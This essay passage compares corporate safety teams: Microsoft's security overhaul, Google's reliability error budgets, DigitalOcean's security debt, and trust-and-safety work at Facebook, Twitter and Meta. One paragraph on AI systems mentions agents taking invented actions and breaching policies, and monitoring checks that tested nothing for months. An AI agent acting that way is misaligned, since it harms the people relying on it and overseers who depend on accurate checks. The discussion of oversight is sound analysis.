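In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated serious hacks, reported that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The board had investigated a 2023 intrusion in which hackers it linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read the email of senior American officials. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The board quoted Gates's memo and concluded that the company had drifted away from it.

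The intrusion is hard to attribute to the break-up of 2014, because nine years and the move to cloud computing came between them. The Security Development Lifecycle had developed around software that customers ran themselves. A cloud company must also protect its own keys and monitor its own systems, which a review before release does not do.

In June 2024, ProPublica published an account by Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft engineer, who said he had spent years urging colleagues to deal with a weakness in a login product. An intruder who controlled a customer's login server could exploit the weakness to forge access to cloud services. Harris said the Security Response Center did not consider a fix urgent because the intruder had to break into the server first. Product managers put off a solution, and Harris said that one feared losing government business. Russian hackers later used the technique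 in the SolarWinds attacks, which came to light in late 2020, a few months after Harris had left Microsoft.

Microsoft replied that it had reviewed the issue several times and that its assessment matched the industry consensus. The response centre's argument had some merit, since an attacker with that much control can do a lot of damage anyway. But it resembles the "theoretical issue" argument that Budd's colleagues had often heard from product groups, except that here the security staff were making it. Harris had no independent body to appeal to.

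Microsoft had started the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, and expanded it after the board's report. In May 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority. The company tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security and made security part of every employee's performance review. It also appointed deputy chief information security officers for its product groups, in an attempt to keep Charney's closeness to the engineers while restoring a reporting line to a central security chief.

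Linking pay to security gives executives more to lose from a failure, which addresses a weakness that the 2002 memo left alone. But executives may meet the milestones Microsoft sets and neglect risks that are harder to measure.

In April 2025 Microsoft reported that the initiative had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, about 22 times the effort of the 2002 halt. That figure measures only effort, and security holes continued to appear. In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations around the world through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first fix for the flaws proved incomplete. SharePoint's code was much older than the initiative, so the attack is poor evidence about how Microsoft now designs software, but the incomplete fix was recent work. The number of launches that deputy security chiefs delayed, and how often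 someone overruled them, would be a better guide to their standing than engineer-months.

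## Google's reliability engineers and the error budget

Microsoft's security staff had to argue with product teams about individual security holes. Google had a similar quarrel between the developers who add features to its online services and the staff who keep those services running. It settled much of this quarrel by having the two sides agree beforehand on how much failure to accept. Releases stop when measured failure exceeds that limit. An outage usually does less harm than a break-in, but the people who try to prevent outages hear the same complaints as other safety teams.

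### Launch gates and ways around them

Site reliability engineering began at Google in 2003, when Ben Treynor Sloss joined the company to run a "Production Team" of seven engineers. His *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book on the subject describes how software companies usually divided the work between developers and operations staff. Developers wanted to launch features, and operations staff wanted nothing to break while they were on call. Changes to a running system cause about 70% of outages, so operations staff had good reason to resist them.

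They did so with launch reviews, which might include a check for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Such a list only gets longer, like the safety clutter that builds up on work sites. Developers learned to have fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", or to split up a product so that fewer of its features needed a review.

Both sides were responding to how their managers judged them. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the book, developers were judged largely on speed and reliability engineers on reliability. Developers also knew more about the effort a release took, while reliability engineers knew more about how the service was behaving. Teams usually reached an informal balance, but nobody could show that it reflected more than negotiating skill.

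### A number agreed in advance

Treynor Sloss argued that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost everything except products such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. People reach a website through phones and home networks that fail much more often than a good service does, so they cannot notice the last fraction of a percent. Achieving that last fraction may also cost more than it is worth. In one of Google's examples, a service earns $1 million and every request is equally valuable. Raising its reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in another $900, so Google should spend no more than that.

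The error budget turns this reasoning into a routine:

1. Product managers set a target for the service, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. A young product may get a lower one. Google gave YouTube a lower target in 2006 than its products for businesses, because YouTube was still changing fast.

2. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, which Roth (2015), a Google engineer, called an "unreliability budget".

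3. A monitoring system, which belongs to neither side, counts the failures.

4. While some of the budget remains, developers may release what they like.

5. When they have used it up, releases stop, except for urgent fixes, until the service is back within its target.

A service with a 99.9% target may fail for 43.2 minutes in 30 days (30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001). Suppose its traffic is steady and on day 5 a faulty release makes half of all requests fail for 50 minutes. That counts as 25 minutes of complete failure, or 58% of the budget. The developers still have 18.2 minutes left and keep releasing. On day 18 another fault takes down the whole service for 22 minutes. The total is now 47 minutes, 3.8 over budget, so releases stop.

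The length of the freeze depends on how the company counts downtime. If it uses a rolling count of the last 30 days, the first outage drops out on day 35. The freeze lasts 17 days, and the developers then have 21.2 minutes of error budget. If the budget resets every 30 days instead, they can release again on day 31, and a team whose second outage came on day 30 would barely notice the freeze. *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) recommends the rolling count for this reason.

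Google has also published a model policy for an imaginary game service. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) allows security fixes during a release freeze and requires a written review of any incident that uses more than 20% of a four-week budget, as both outages in the example would. If the two sides disagree about the calculation or what to do about it, the chief technology officer decides. Google Cloud describes a graded version, in which reliability engineers block releases if the 30-day budget is used up and nobody has found the cause. If the 90-day budget is also used up, they ask senior executives to assign more engineers to the problem.

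### Guards who write software

The reliability engineers worked in their own teams, within a group that Treynor Sloss had founded and managed. Between 50 and 60% of the people he hired had passed Google's standard hiring process for software engineers. The rest had come close and knew more about networks or operating systems. Engineers could transfer easily between these teams and the development teams. Developers would have found it hard to dismiss the reliability engineers as outsiders who didn't understand software, a common problem for NASA's safety staff.

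Google also limits routine operations work, such as answering alarms and doing manual repairs, to half of the reliability engineers' time. They spend the rest writing software that makes the service run with less help. When a service pushes operations work over the limit, the team hands the excess back to the service's developers. Until the load falls, those developers have to deal with the bugs and take turns on call, which may mean being woken at night.

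Google's reliability engineers protect their standing by limiting the chores they do, whereas the radiation officers at Eastern gained standing by taking chores on. Scale probably explains the difference. A laboratory produces a modest amount of waste, but the manual work on a popular website grows with its traffic, and a team that did all of it would have no time for anything else. Google's engineers still do enough manual work to know how the service fails.

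After every significant incident, staff write a review of what happened, what caused it and what they will change, without blaming anyone. Treynor Sloss particularly valued reviews of incidents that had set off no alarm, because they probably revealed gaps in the monitoring. An error budget gives a company another reason to avoid blame, because the budget depends on an accurate count of failures, and engineers who fear punishment may hide or relabel them.

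### Why the two complaints lose their force

Engineers can hardly call the freeze overhead imposed by someone else, because their own product managers chose the target and everyone knew that missing it would lead to a freeze. While the service works well, the budget doesn't delay developers at all. It is also hard to call the reliability engineer who stops a release a zealot, because that engineer is acting on a measurement and nobody has to estimate the chance that a particular launch will fail.

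Developers with error budget left do not have to show that a release is safe, but once they exceed the budget, even a good argument for a new feature will not normally get it released. Kroll and colleagues recommend committing to this kind of rule in advance.

Error budgets also make product managers bear more of the consequences of a failure, because it may delay their own next launch. Google found that developers who had nearly used up their budget asked for more testing themselves and became "self-policing".

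People can still argue about which errors should count against the budget. Under Thurgood's policy, a team may keep developing features during a freeze if a company-wide network fault caused the outage, or if the monitoring recorded errors that affected no users. These disputes are narrower than disputes over whether a launch is dangerous, and there is usually evidence to settle them. Nearly all of this information comes from Google's own engineers describing a system they built. They don't compare it with similar services run without error budgets, so their account is better evidence of how the system works than of how much it improves reliability.

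### Exceptions to the freeze

Reliability engineers with an error budget still need the authority to stop launches. *Embracing Risk* adds in brackets that developers police themselves only if the reliability engineers can "actually stop launches". Treynor Sloss conceded that developers might not accept a freeze for the rest of a quarter unless their managers required it.

Hilton and colleagues, who also worked at Google, treated a freeze as a last resort. If a single bad day uses up a month's budget, by their arithmetic releases would have to stop for a month, which they admit "may not be acceptable". They suggest milder responses, such as raising the share of developers' time devoted to reliability from 5% to 50%. A freeze can also lead to failures after it ends if developers keep writing features during it, because all the changes then reach users together. Google expects an unusual number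 of failures in the week after a holiday freeze.

They also describe a "silver bullet", a limited right for product managers to release an essential feature during a freeze, perhaps because of a conference. Using one counts as a failure and requires a review of how it became necessary. Managers can therefore overrule the reliability engineers, but only openly and with some consequences for themselves. NASA's Marshall centre, by contrast, had quietly set aside its launch constraints.

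Managers can escape a freeze more quietly by loosening the reliability target. Google allows this when a team has trouble launching features. It may be sensible if the target was stricter than users needed, but Lehman also raised its risk limits when its holdings exceeded them. A company could guard against misuse by changing targets only at scheduled reviews, and never during a freeze.

Good figures on how often companies override their freezes are hard to find. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020), a survey report by Google and the publisher O'Reilly, found that 46% of respondents used reliability targets. Of these, about 90% took some action after missing one. For 55%, the only response was internal and non-disciplinary, which could mean a freeze or a meeting. More than half did not review their targets regularly, and 12% had set their strictest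 target at 100%, which leaves no error budget.

### Security debt at DigitalOcean

Security staff have tried to copy the error budget. Thomson and Laing (2019) proposed doing so in a conference talk, *Extending the Error Budget Model to Security and Feature Freshness*. *SecSRE* (Muppuri and Agarwal, 2025) proposes a "breach budget", with sample targets such as fixing 99% of critical holes within seven days. An attacker may need only one critical hole, and a company with 200 could meet that target with two still open.

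DigitalOcean, a cloud computing company, has used a version of the error budget since 2022. Kalfus and Lisko, who helped run the programme, write that their security team used to set a deadline for fixing every vulnerability. Developers often dropped other work to fix minor ones and were then annoyed when a serious one arrived, because the team had come to look as though it was raising false alarms.

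DigitalOcean replaced the deadlines with "security debt". Each hole has a weight w for its severity and an allowance of a days. If it has been open for t days, its debt is

w × max(0, t − a).

Suppose a serious hole has a weight of 10 and an allowance of 7 days, while a minor one has a weight of 1 and an allowance of 30. After 37 days the serious hole has a debt of 300 and the minor one a debt of 7, so developers can see which to fix first. Each part of the business agreed with the security team on how much debt it could carry, and product managers now decide when to do the work. The security team steps in only if someone strays far from the agreed level.

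Two weeks after the launch, 77% of teams were within their limits. The company had aimed for 75% and raised its goal to 80%. Such quick success may mean that the limits were generous. Kalfus and Lisko quote colleagues who like the system, and other departments have copied it, which is good evidence that it improved the security team's legitimacy within the company. Kalfus and Lisko give no figures on break-ins, and security debt measures only how fast developers fix known holes.

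### Harms that do not fit in a budget

Error budgets work best for failures that are frequent, easy to count and possible to undo. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a 99.99% target may fail 250 of them, so monitoring can show within hours that something is wrong. Suppose instead that one release in 1,000 would cause a disaster and a company makes 100 releases a year. The company has a 61% chance of going five years without a disaster (0.999⁵⁰⁰), and its budget would look untouched throughout.

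One remedy is to count warning signs instead of disasters. NASA would have used up a budget for debris strikes on the early shuttle flights, whereas a budget for lost shuttles would have given it no warning before Columbia. But someone has to decide which signs matter, and NASA's managers had decided that foam strikes did not.

Counting errors also gives minor and serious failures the same weight. *Embracing Risk* compares two faults in an address book. One stops some profile pictures from loading, and the other shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Both might produce the same number of errors, but Google's engineers would shut down the whole service to stop the second.

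Google has since concluded that it needs another method for such harms. In an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, its engineers wrote that error budgets had suited simpler web services, but that some losses, such as privacy breaches, now require "error budgets of zero". A budget of zero runs out only once the private data is already public, which is too late to prevent the harm. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Snover recalls that Treynor Sloss recruited him to find a way to balance reliability and innovation "without the loss".

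The method they adopted, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers name a loss they cannot accept, then work backwards through the commands and information that could cause it. The USENIX article applies it to a 2021 outage involving software that took unused computing capacity away from Google's services. Because of a wrong measurement, the software scheduled a cut that would leave a critical service with too little capacity. It waited several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it alerted nobody, and the cut then caused a serious outage. An error budget would not have revealed the problem during those weeks, because nothing had yet failed.

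Google's engineers found hundreds of dangerous scenarios this way, but they cannot use the analysis to settle an argument as they can with an error budget. Klein, who works on Google Maps, says in the podcast that accurate probabilities are very hard to get without many samples. His team instead considers how many ways a loss could happen and what preventing it would cost. Snover adds that the original method requires engineers to deal with every hazard, which he thinks is unrealistic for commercial software. Someone must therefore choose which hazards to leave alone, and the safety team must again persuade people.

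Engineers who run AI systems face similar difficulties. Bloomberg (2025) presented a 99.9% target for a language-model service, under which a request counts as successful if it comes back without a server error, even if the answer is wrong or dangerous. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists a system that gave outdated guidance on banking rules for 120 days before anyone noticed, four times as long as a 30-day budget period. The monitoring itself may also be broken. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent system whose developers discovered that 67 of their automatic checks had tested nothing for months.

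*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes an error budget for AI agents' decisions that would count invented actions and policy breaches as well as ordinary faults. As the agents used up the budget, they would need human approval for more of their actions. The Navy similarly limits how deep uncertified submarines can dive. With a 99.9% target and 100,000 decisions, the agents could make 100 bad ones. The budget would count a misfiled invoice the same as a deleted customer database, so a company would still need separate rules for actions it could not undo. Companies can also set thresholds for test results, as Anthropic and xAI do for dangerous capabilities in their models, so that they can act before anyone is hurt.

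## Trust and safety staff at Facebook and Twitter

Trust-and-safety staff at online platforms often have to persuade colleagues that a harm exists, whereas Google's developers and reliability engineers could agree that a failed request was a failure. A post that one person finds hateful or misleading may be another person's political opinion, so colleagues can call these staff censors, just as they might call a safety officer elsewhere a zealot.

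### From moderators to engineers

Internet companies have used the phrase "trust and safety" since at least 1999, and eBay was an early adopter, according to *Content Moderation Futures* (2025). At first, people improvised the work. In a discussion published by Tech Policy Press, a speaker described how someone like Del Harvey, who ran trust and safety in Twitter's early years, would notice a problem and have to work out a response from scratch. As the platforms grew, companies wrote formal policies and hired many moderators to apply them. Meta, Facebook's parent company, now reports that 40,000 people work on safety and security.

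A company can treat moderation as a support cost, like a help desk, because the cost grows with the number of users and moderators remove posts one at a time without changing the product. But by 2016, Facebook's researchers were finding harms that moderators could not remove. In a presentation that year, Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company, reported that more than a third of large German political groups contained extremist content. She found that Facebook's recommendation tools led to 64% of all decisions to join an extremist group.

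*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) used internal documents and interviews to describe what the company did about such findings. In 2017 Facebook created "Integrity Teams" of engineers and data scientists, who looked for ways to reduce the spread of spam, fake news and clickbait. A task force called Common Ground worked on political division. Another team, Civic Integrity, protected elections. It had 200 people when it recruited the product manager Frances Haugen in 2019, according to Fortune (2021), and about 300 by the end of 2020.

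Trust and safety had become technical work, and it now affected engagement (time spent, likes, shares and comments), which line managers cared about most. Facebook chose which posts to show people largely by predicting engagement. Common Ground warned that some of its own proposals might reduce it and called them "antigrowth".

Five former employees said that members of Civic Integrity also took an informal oath to put the public's interest before Facebook's. Such an oath may hold a team together through unpopular work, but it also shows the rest of the company that the team's first loyalty is not to the company.

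### "Eat Your Veggies"

Most safety teams review what engineers want to launch, but at Facebook the integrity engineers had to submit their own safety measures for review. Every significant change they proposed to how posts were ranked needed approval from engineering managers and from the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Staff called the process "Eat Your Veggies". Joel Kaplan, who ran public policy and had worked in George W. Bush's White House, played a central part in it.

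The other departments therefore had a form of stop authority over the safety team, and the integrity staff carried the burden of proof. Bad reviews from the policy staff ended an attempt to build a system to identify extremely partisan content. The review process also stopped a plan to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait.

Lindsey Shepard, a marketing director who helped set up the reviews, told Horwitz and Seetharaman that the reviews arose from a reasonable fear that overzealous engineers would let their politics influence the platform. She thought some engineers had overreacted to Facebook's perceived failings in the 2016 election. People who heard Kaplan said he called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic". Kaplan said he had approved some changes and was trying to bring rigour to the rest.

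Shepard and Kaplan had a point. Common Ground had ruled out trying to change people's beliefs, but it admitted that its work would require Facebook to "take a moral stance", and nobody had elected the company's engineers to do that. The integrity staff also found more accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a rule against misleading headlines reduced conservatives' reach more.

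Suppose that 200 conservative pages and 100 liberal ones publish clickbait, and a new rule demotes them all. Kaplan's staff could call the rule biased because it demotes twice as many conservative pages, while the engineers could call it neutral because it applies the same standard to every page. A better test would be how often the rule demotes pages that do not publish clickbait, and whether those mistakes fall mostly on one side.

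### What happened to Sparing Sharing

Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, joined Facebook in January 2017 to lead the integrity team for the news feed. Within months he was trying to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items had far more influence on Facebook's ranking than someone who responded to 15. Facebook's data showed that the hyperactive accounts were much more partisan than average. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts.

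Uribe's team proposed a change called "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of content that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. The far left and the far right would have lost the most reach, and people in the middle would have gained influence. Facebook's data scientists thought it would also help against spam and against campaigns like Russia's in 2016.

According to people who heard the discussion, Kaplan and other executives asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared enthusiastically to sell cookies. Kaplan later said he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with devoted followers. The question was fair, because a rule aimed at bots will sometimes catch enthusiastic users. But a hypothetical example could not show how often that would happen. Checking a random sample of a few hundred hyperactive accounts would have given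 a rough estimate.

The dispute went to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who heard both sides in a short meeting. He told the team to go ahead but to cut the strength of the change by 80%. People briefed on the meeting said he also asked not to be brought something like that again. That request may have mattered more than the 80% cut, because disputes that the review could not settle went to him. Uribe left within the year.

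Other proposals were rejected outright. In December 2020, a departing Facebook data scientist posted a memo, *Political Influences on Content Policy*, which said that a change to the groups Facebook recommended had been vetoed that July. The stated reason was that some producers would lose traffic and might accuse Facebook of political bias during the election. The quoted objection did not include any claim that the change would be ineffective.

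In terms of the inequality epL > D, the objectors were adding political retaliation to D, the downside of acting. Retaliation was a real risk, because angry politicians can investigate or regulate a company. But the people estimating that risk were responsible for keeping politicians happy, which gave them a strong incentive to estimate high.

### One department for rules and for governments

The staff who wrote Facebook's content rules worked in the same part of the company as those who dealt with governments. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, called this "a core problem" in May 2020, and an engineering lead in Civic Integrity made the same complaint the next month. NASA's shuttle programme had a similar conflict because it set safety requirements and was also responsible for the schedule.

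The data scientist proposed a firewall like the one between a newspaper's editors and its business side, and noted that Facebook already kept the enforcement of its advertising rules separate. One colleague replied that Twitter gave the two functions separate reporting lines. Another objected that Facebook was already "censoring more & more" and that the memo barely considered freedom of speech. The data scientist conceded that the trade-off was hard and the argument not fully coherent, but still argued that a company could hold firm views about content without favouring a party.

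Policy staff could feel powerless too. Katie Harbath, Facebook's director of public policy for global elections, had worked for the Republican Party and then for Kaplan. In a Wall Street Journal profile that WWSG republished, Sahar Massachi, a former integrity worker, called her "the face of the people who told us 'no'" and "the honorable opposition". Harbath said she spent 80% of her time on complaints and potential public relations crises. She resigned when the company turned down her plan to prepare for the 2024 elections, and later joined Massachi's institute to argue for tighter rules on social media.

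### How a growth metric can undo a safety measure

The way Facebook measured success also made integrity staff's work harder. Haugen, quoted by BNN Bloomberg, said a data scientist might drop a useful long-term change because it would not show results within three or six months. CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* describes a 2020 resignation letter in which an integrity researcher wrote that decision-makers had repeatedly "prematurely stifled" promising measures.

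A measure that survived review could still fail after launch. The departing data scientist explained how in another post, about a technique called de-amplification. In simplified form, Facebook gave each post a score

V = γ₁U + γ₂W,

where U is the engagement expected from the person who sees the post, and W is the engagement expected from others if that person passes it on. De-amplification lowers γ₂, the weight on W, for posts that are likely to be bad.

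Suppose a clickbait post has a U of 2 and a W of 8, and both weights start at 1. Its score is 10. Halving γ₂ reduces the score to 6, so fewer people see the post. But the data scientist believed that Facebook still judged experiments by total engagement, which would count the full 10. An engineer could therefore find another signal that pushed the same clickbait back up, report a gain in engagement, and launch the change without knowing that it undid a safety measure.

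The post also criticised de-amplification itself as an inefficient way to reduce bad content. The data scientist suggested thinking of a team's goal as engagement minus β times the prevalence of bad content, where β is how much engagement the company would give up for each unit of reduction in prevalence. Agreeing on β in advance would serve part of the purpose of Google's error budget. Teams would no longer have to argue about the value of safety at each launch, though they would still have to agree on what counted as bad.

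In September 2018, senior managers told Facebook's news feed staff that priorities were shifting "away from societal good to individual value". Chris Cox, the chief product officer who had championed the integrity projects, left several months later. He had lost most of his fights over them, but his departure left the staff without a senior ally.

### The break-up of Civic Integrity

Facebook broke up Civic Integrity in early December 2020, a month after the presidential election. It also removed many of its election safeguards by mid-December, according to Fortune (2021), although an election war room stayed open until after the inauguration. On 6 January 2021 supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol, and some of them had used Facebook to organise.

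Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president for integrity, denied that the company had disbanded the team. He said the team had joined a larger group, Central Integrity, so that methods developed for elections could help with other subjects, such as health. Microsoft had made a similar case for breaking up its security group in 2014, and Meta later dispersed its responsible AI team. The argument has some merit, since a tool that slows the spread of false claims about voting may also work on false claims about vaccines.

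Former employees gave reporters a different reason. In an account carried by Nieman Lab, they said managers had grown weary of the team's criticisms. An internal Facebook review later described the "meteoric" growth of groups that imitated Stop the Steal, a group that disputed the election result and that Facebook had banned. Nobody can tell whether an intact team would have slowed their growth, because Facebook lifted safeguards at about the same time as it dispersed the staff, many of whom were on leave or had moved to other jobs after an exhausting election.

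Haugen contacted Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal on the day of the break-up. In an interview transcribed in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022), she said that a company changes only if its leaders choose a group to go first and then protect them. She took the break-up as a sign that Facebook's leaders had stopped doing so. Afterward she had a new boss and spent months rebuilding her credibility in another part of the company. Staff who are moved to other teams keep their skills but have to earn legitimacy again with colleagues who do not know them. Before she left in May 2021, she copied thousands of pages of internal documents, which her lawyers gave to Congress.

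In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, rejected the charge that the company ignored its own research. He wrote that some proposals have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, and that failing to act on every idea does not mean ignoring researchers. He is right that a list of rejected proposals does not by itself show placation. One would also need to know how many proposals the company accepted, how much it weakened them, and why it refused the rest.

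Facebook also said it had spent billions of dollars and hired tens of thousands of people to prevent harm. Those figures are evidence against the charge that it did not care, but they show little about how much authority those people had. A company can employ 40,000 people to enforce its rules and still refuse to let 300 of them change how it ranks posts. Haugen considered even the staff shortage she had seen a "chosen constraint," because the company was so profitable.

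### Twitter after October 2022

Twitter (now X) had separated the people who wrote its content rules from those who dealt with governments, as critics wanted Facebook to do. That separation gave its safety staff little protection when Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and made deep cuts.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to make the company disclose its staff numbers. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives them for the day before the purchase and for seven months later:

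| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Trust-and-safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Twitter kept most of the contractors who applied its rules to individual posts but lost four-fifths of the engineers who could build better tools or change the product. In that respect it moved back towards treating trust and safety as a support cost. Twitter had no staff who worked only on hateful conduct before or after the purchase, so broader teams handled it.

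The company also dropped its outside advisers. The day after Musk took over, he said that Twitter would form a council on content moderation and would reinstate no accounts before the council met. Four weeks later Twitter announced that it was reinstating banned accounts. It disbanded its existing Trust and Safety Council in December and did not replace it with another body of outside experts. By the end of May it had reinstated 6,103 accounts, a figure that apparently covers only Australia. It had suspended 194 of these for hateful conduct, and it gave none of the reinstated accounts extra scrutiny.

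The median time Twitter took to respond to a report of hate rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. Delays matter more for direct messages because Twitter had no automatic tools to detect hate there and relied entirely on users' reports.

Evidence on the amount of hate comes mostly from outside the company. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that eSafety cites, found that the weekly average of English-language antisemitic tweets rose from 6,204 before the purchase to 12,762 afterwards. Researchers at the University of Southern California found that the amount of hate hateful users posted each day nearly doubled.

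X's own figures on user reports are harder to interpret. The company received about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the 277 days before the purchase and 830,000 in the 216 days after it, a 23% increase in the daily rate. It upheld fewer than 1% of them in both periods, and the number it upheld per day rose by only 7%. Hate may have increased less than users thought, or the company may have missed more of it.

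X argued that reach matters more than the number of posts. In July 2023 it reported that it had labelled more than 700,000 hateful posts and said the labels reduced a post's reach by 81%. The institute found that the number of antisemitic tweets had doubled. To keep total exposure unchanged, their average reach would have had to fall by about half, which would have required X to label more than 60% of them. X did not report what percentage it labelled, and its labels and the institute's count cover different periods.

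None of this isolates the effect of the staff cuts, because Twitter dismissed staff, reinstated accounts and changed its policies within a few months. People who wanted to post abuse may also have taken the new owner's arrival as permission. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner and a former Twitter employee, called the combination "a perfect storm" in eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. The cuts are easier to link to the slower responses than to the rise in hate.

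### When the complaint becomes political

The charge of censorship had powerful supporters outside the company, whereas engineers who call a safety team zealots can make its work unpleasant but seldom have such allies. As early as 2019, Republican senators complained to Facebook about a fact-check of an anti-abortion video. According to the data scientist's memo, Facebook then exempted the post from fact-checking under a draft policy that it never formally adopted. The fact-checkers' own network investigated and upheld the original verdict, but said the fact-checkers should have disclosed links to an advocacy group.

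On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using independent fact-checkers. Users would instead add notes to misleading posts, as on X, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg’s Immoderate Proposal* (2025). Meta also said it would rely much less on automatically detecting and demoting content, and would move its trust-and-safety teams from California to Texas. It presented the changes as a defence of free expression. Kaplan, whose department had reviewed the integrity staff's proposals, had just become the company's chief global affairs officer.

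The Bulwark's *Zuckerberg vs. Democracy* cites reports that many employees felt blindsided when Meta abandoned its safety measures without consulting staff in the usual way. Integrity engineers had once needed approval from five groups to change how posts were ranked. If those reports are right, Meta required less internal agreement to abandon its safety measures than it had required to introduce them.

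Some of the changes may still have been improvements. Automatic systems remove lawful and harmless posts, and users had reason to resent that. But Meta could have tested the changes in one country or on one subject first, and compared the resulting amounts of harmful content and wrongful removals.

Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 people who worked in trust and safety for *The end of trust and safety?* (2025), a study of what such reversals had done to the profession. They found that layoffs, reorganisations and narrower duties had weakened the field across the industry, and that political attacks on moderation and changes in executives' priorities were major causes. One participant, quoted by Tech Policy Press, suspected that several companies were testing "how little moderation they can do". Another thought a chief executive would do the right thing only if it also maximised shareholder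 value.

Staffing figures such as Twitter's suggest that the decline the interviewees described was real, though people who have lost jobs or influence may overestimate the damage.

Few of these workers protested in public. Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025) notes that no leader in the field seemed to have publicly resigned over the policy reversals. It also describes a shift from defending human rights to helping companies comply with the law. Practitioners told Techdirt that politicians attacked them as censors while regulators asked them to solve problems that moderation cannot solve.

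Compliance work gives a team under this kind of attack one advantage, because its staff can say "the law requires it" without defending a moral view of what people should post. But a product manager can ask which law requires an unpopular safety feature, as the coordinators at Eastern did with the closed-door rule.

### When warnings become evidence

Testimony at a trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026 showed how a well-being team can serve a purpose other than the one its members joined for. Several American states accused Meta of harming children and misleading the public about it. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on teenagers' well-being at Instagram in 2022 and 2023, testified that he had told his manager that few people used the team's safety tools. He said the manager replied that the team "exists partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits",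 according to Daily Journal's *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports the word as "primarily" instead of "partially".

One of those tools, Take a Break, prompted people to stop after they had been scrolling for a long time, but only if they had turned it on. Volichenko said that 0.165% of teenagers did so. In testimony reported by The Jerusalem Post (2026), Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, put the share in the low single digits and said that most teenagers did not want the feature. When Instagram launched it in 2021, Mosseri had written that more than 90% of teenagers who turned it on in early tests kept it on. At Volichenko's rate, that would mean about 1,500 of every million teenagers turned it on and kept it on. Meta could truthfully tell a regulator that it had built the tool and that its users liked it, even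 though almost nobody was using it.

According to an internal document also shown to jurors, the company sometimes complied with regulators "in the most minimal or literal way possible". The Instagram design director who was asked about the passage said he did not remember whether he had written it.

Meta settled with the states on 26 August for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The terms, which needed the court's approval, require it to hide the number of likes on posts from everyone under 18. Instagram had tested hiding like counts in January 2020. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* explains that the test followed research linking fewer likes to worse mental health in some teenagers. Meta maintained that the results were inconclusive. The states presented evidence that Meta had expected to lose 1% of its advertising revenue and then declined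 to hide the counts by default. Meta would have borne that loss, while any benefit would have gone to its users.

The states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, as the privacy group EPIC points out. Staff whose warnings had little effect inside the company therefore helped to change the product years later, through a court. But executives at other companies may conclude that it is safer not to do such research. Clegg wrote in 2021 that it would be "really worrisome" if Facebook did not do this sort of research, yet Platformer reports that Meta sharply reduced it after Haugen's disclosures.

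The settlement also provides for an independent auditor with broad access to Meta's information. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the auditor may take concerns directly to the states' attorneys general. Uribe's team, by contrast, had no one else to appeal to when Zuckerberg overruled it.

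## Responsible AI teams at Google, Microsoft and Meta

Responsible-AI staff often warn about harms that nobody has yet measured, such as a language model repeating prejudices or an image generator copying artists' styles. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) dates most technology companies' active interest in responsible AI to 2018. By the end of 2023, Google had lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team, and Meta had dispersed its responsible AI team.

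### A disputed paper at Google

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru was known for a 2018 study which found that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time but made almost no mistakes with white men. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper about large language models, which are AI systems that produce text. According to AI News (2021), they questioned whether such models could be too big and whether the models increased prejudice and inequality. The subject was awkward for Google because such models help create search engines (Fortune, 2020).

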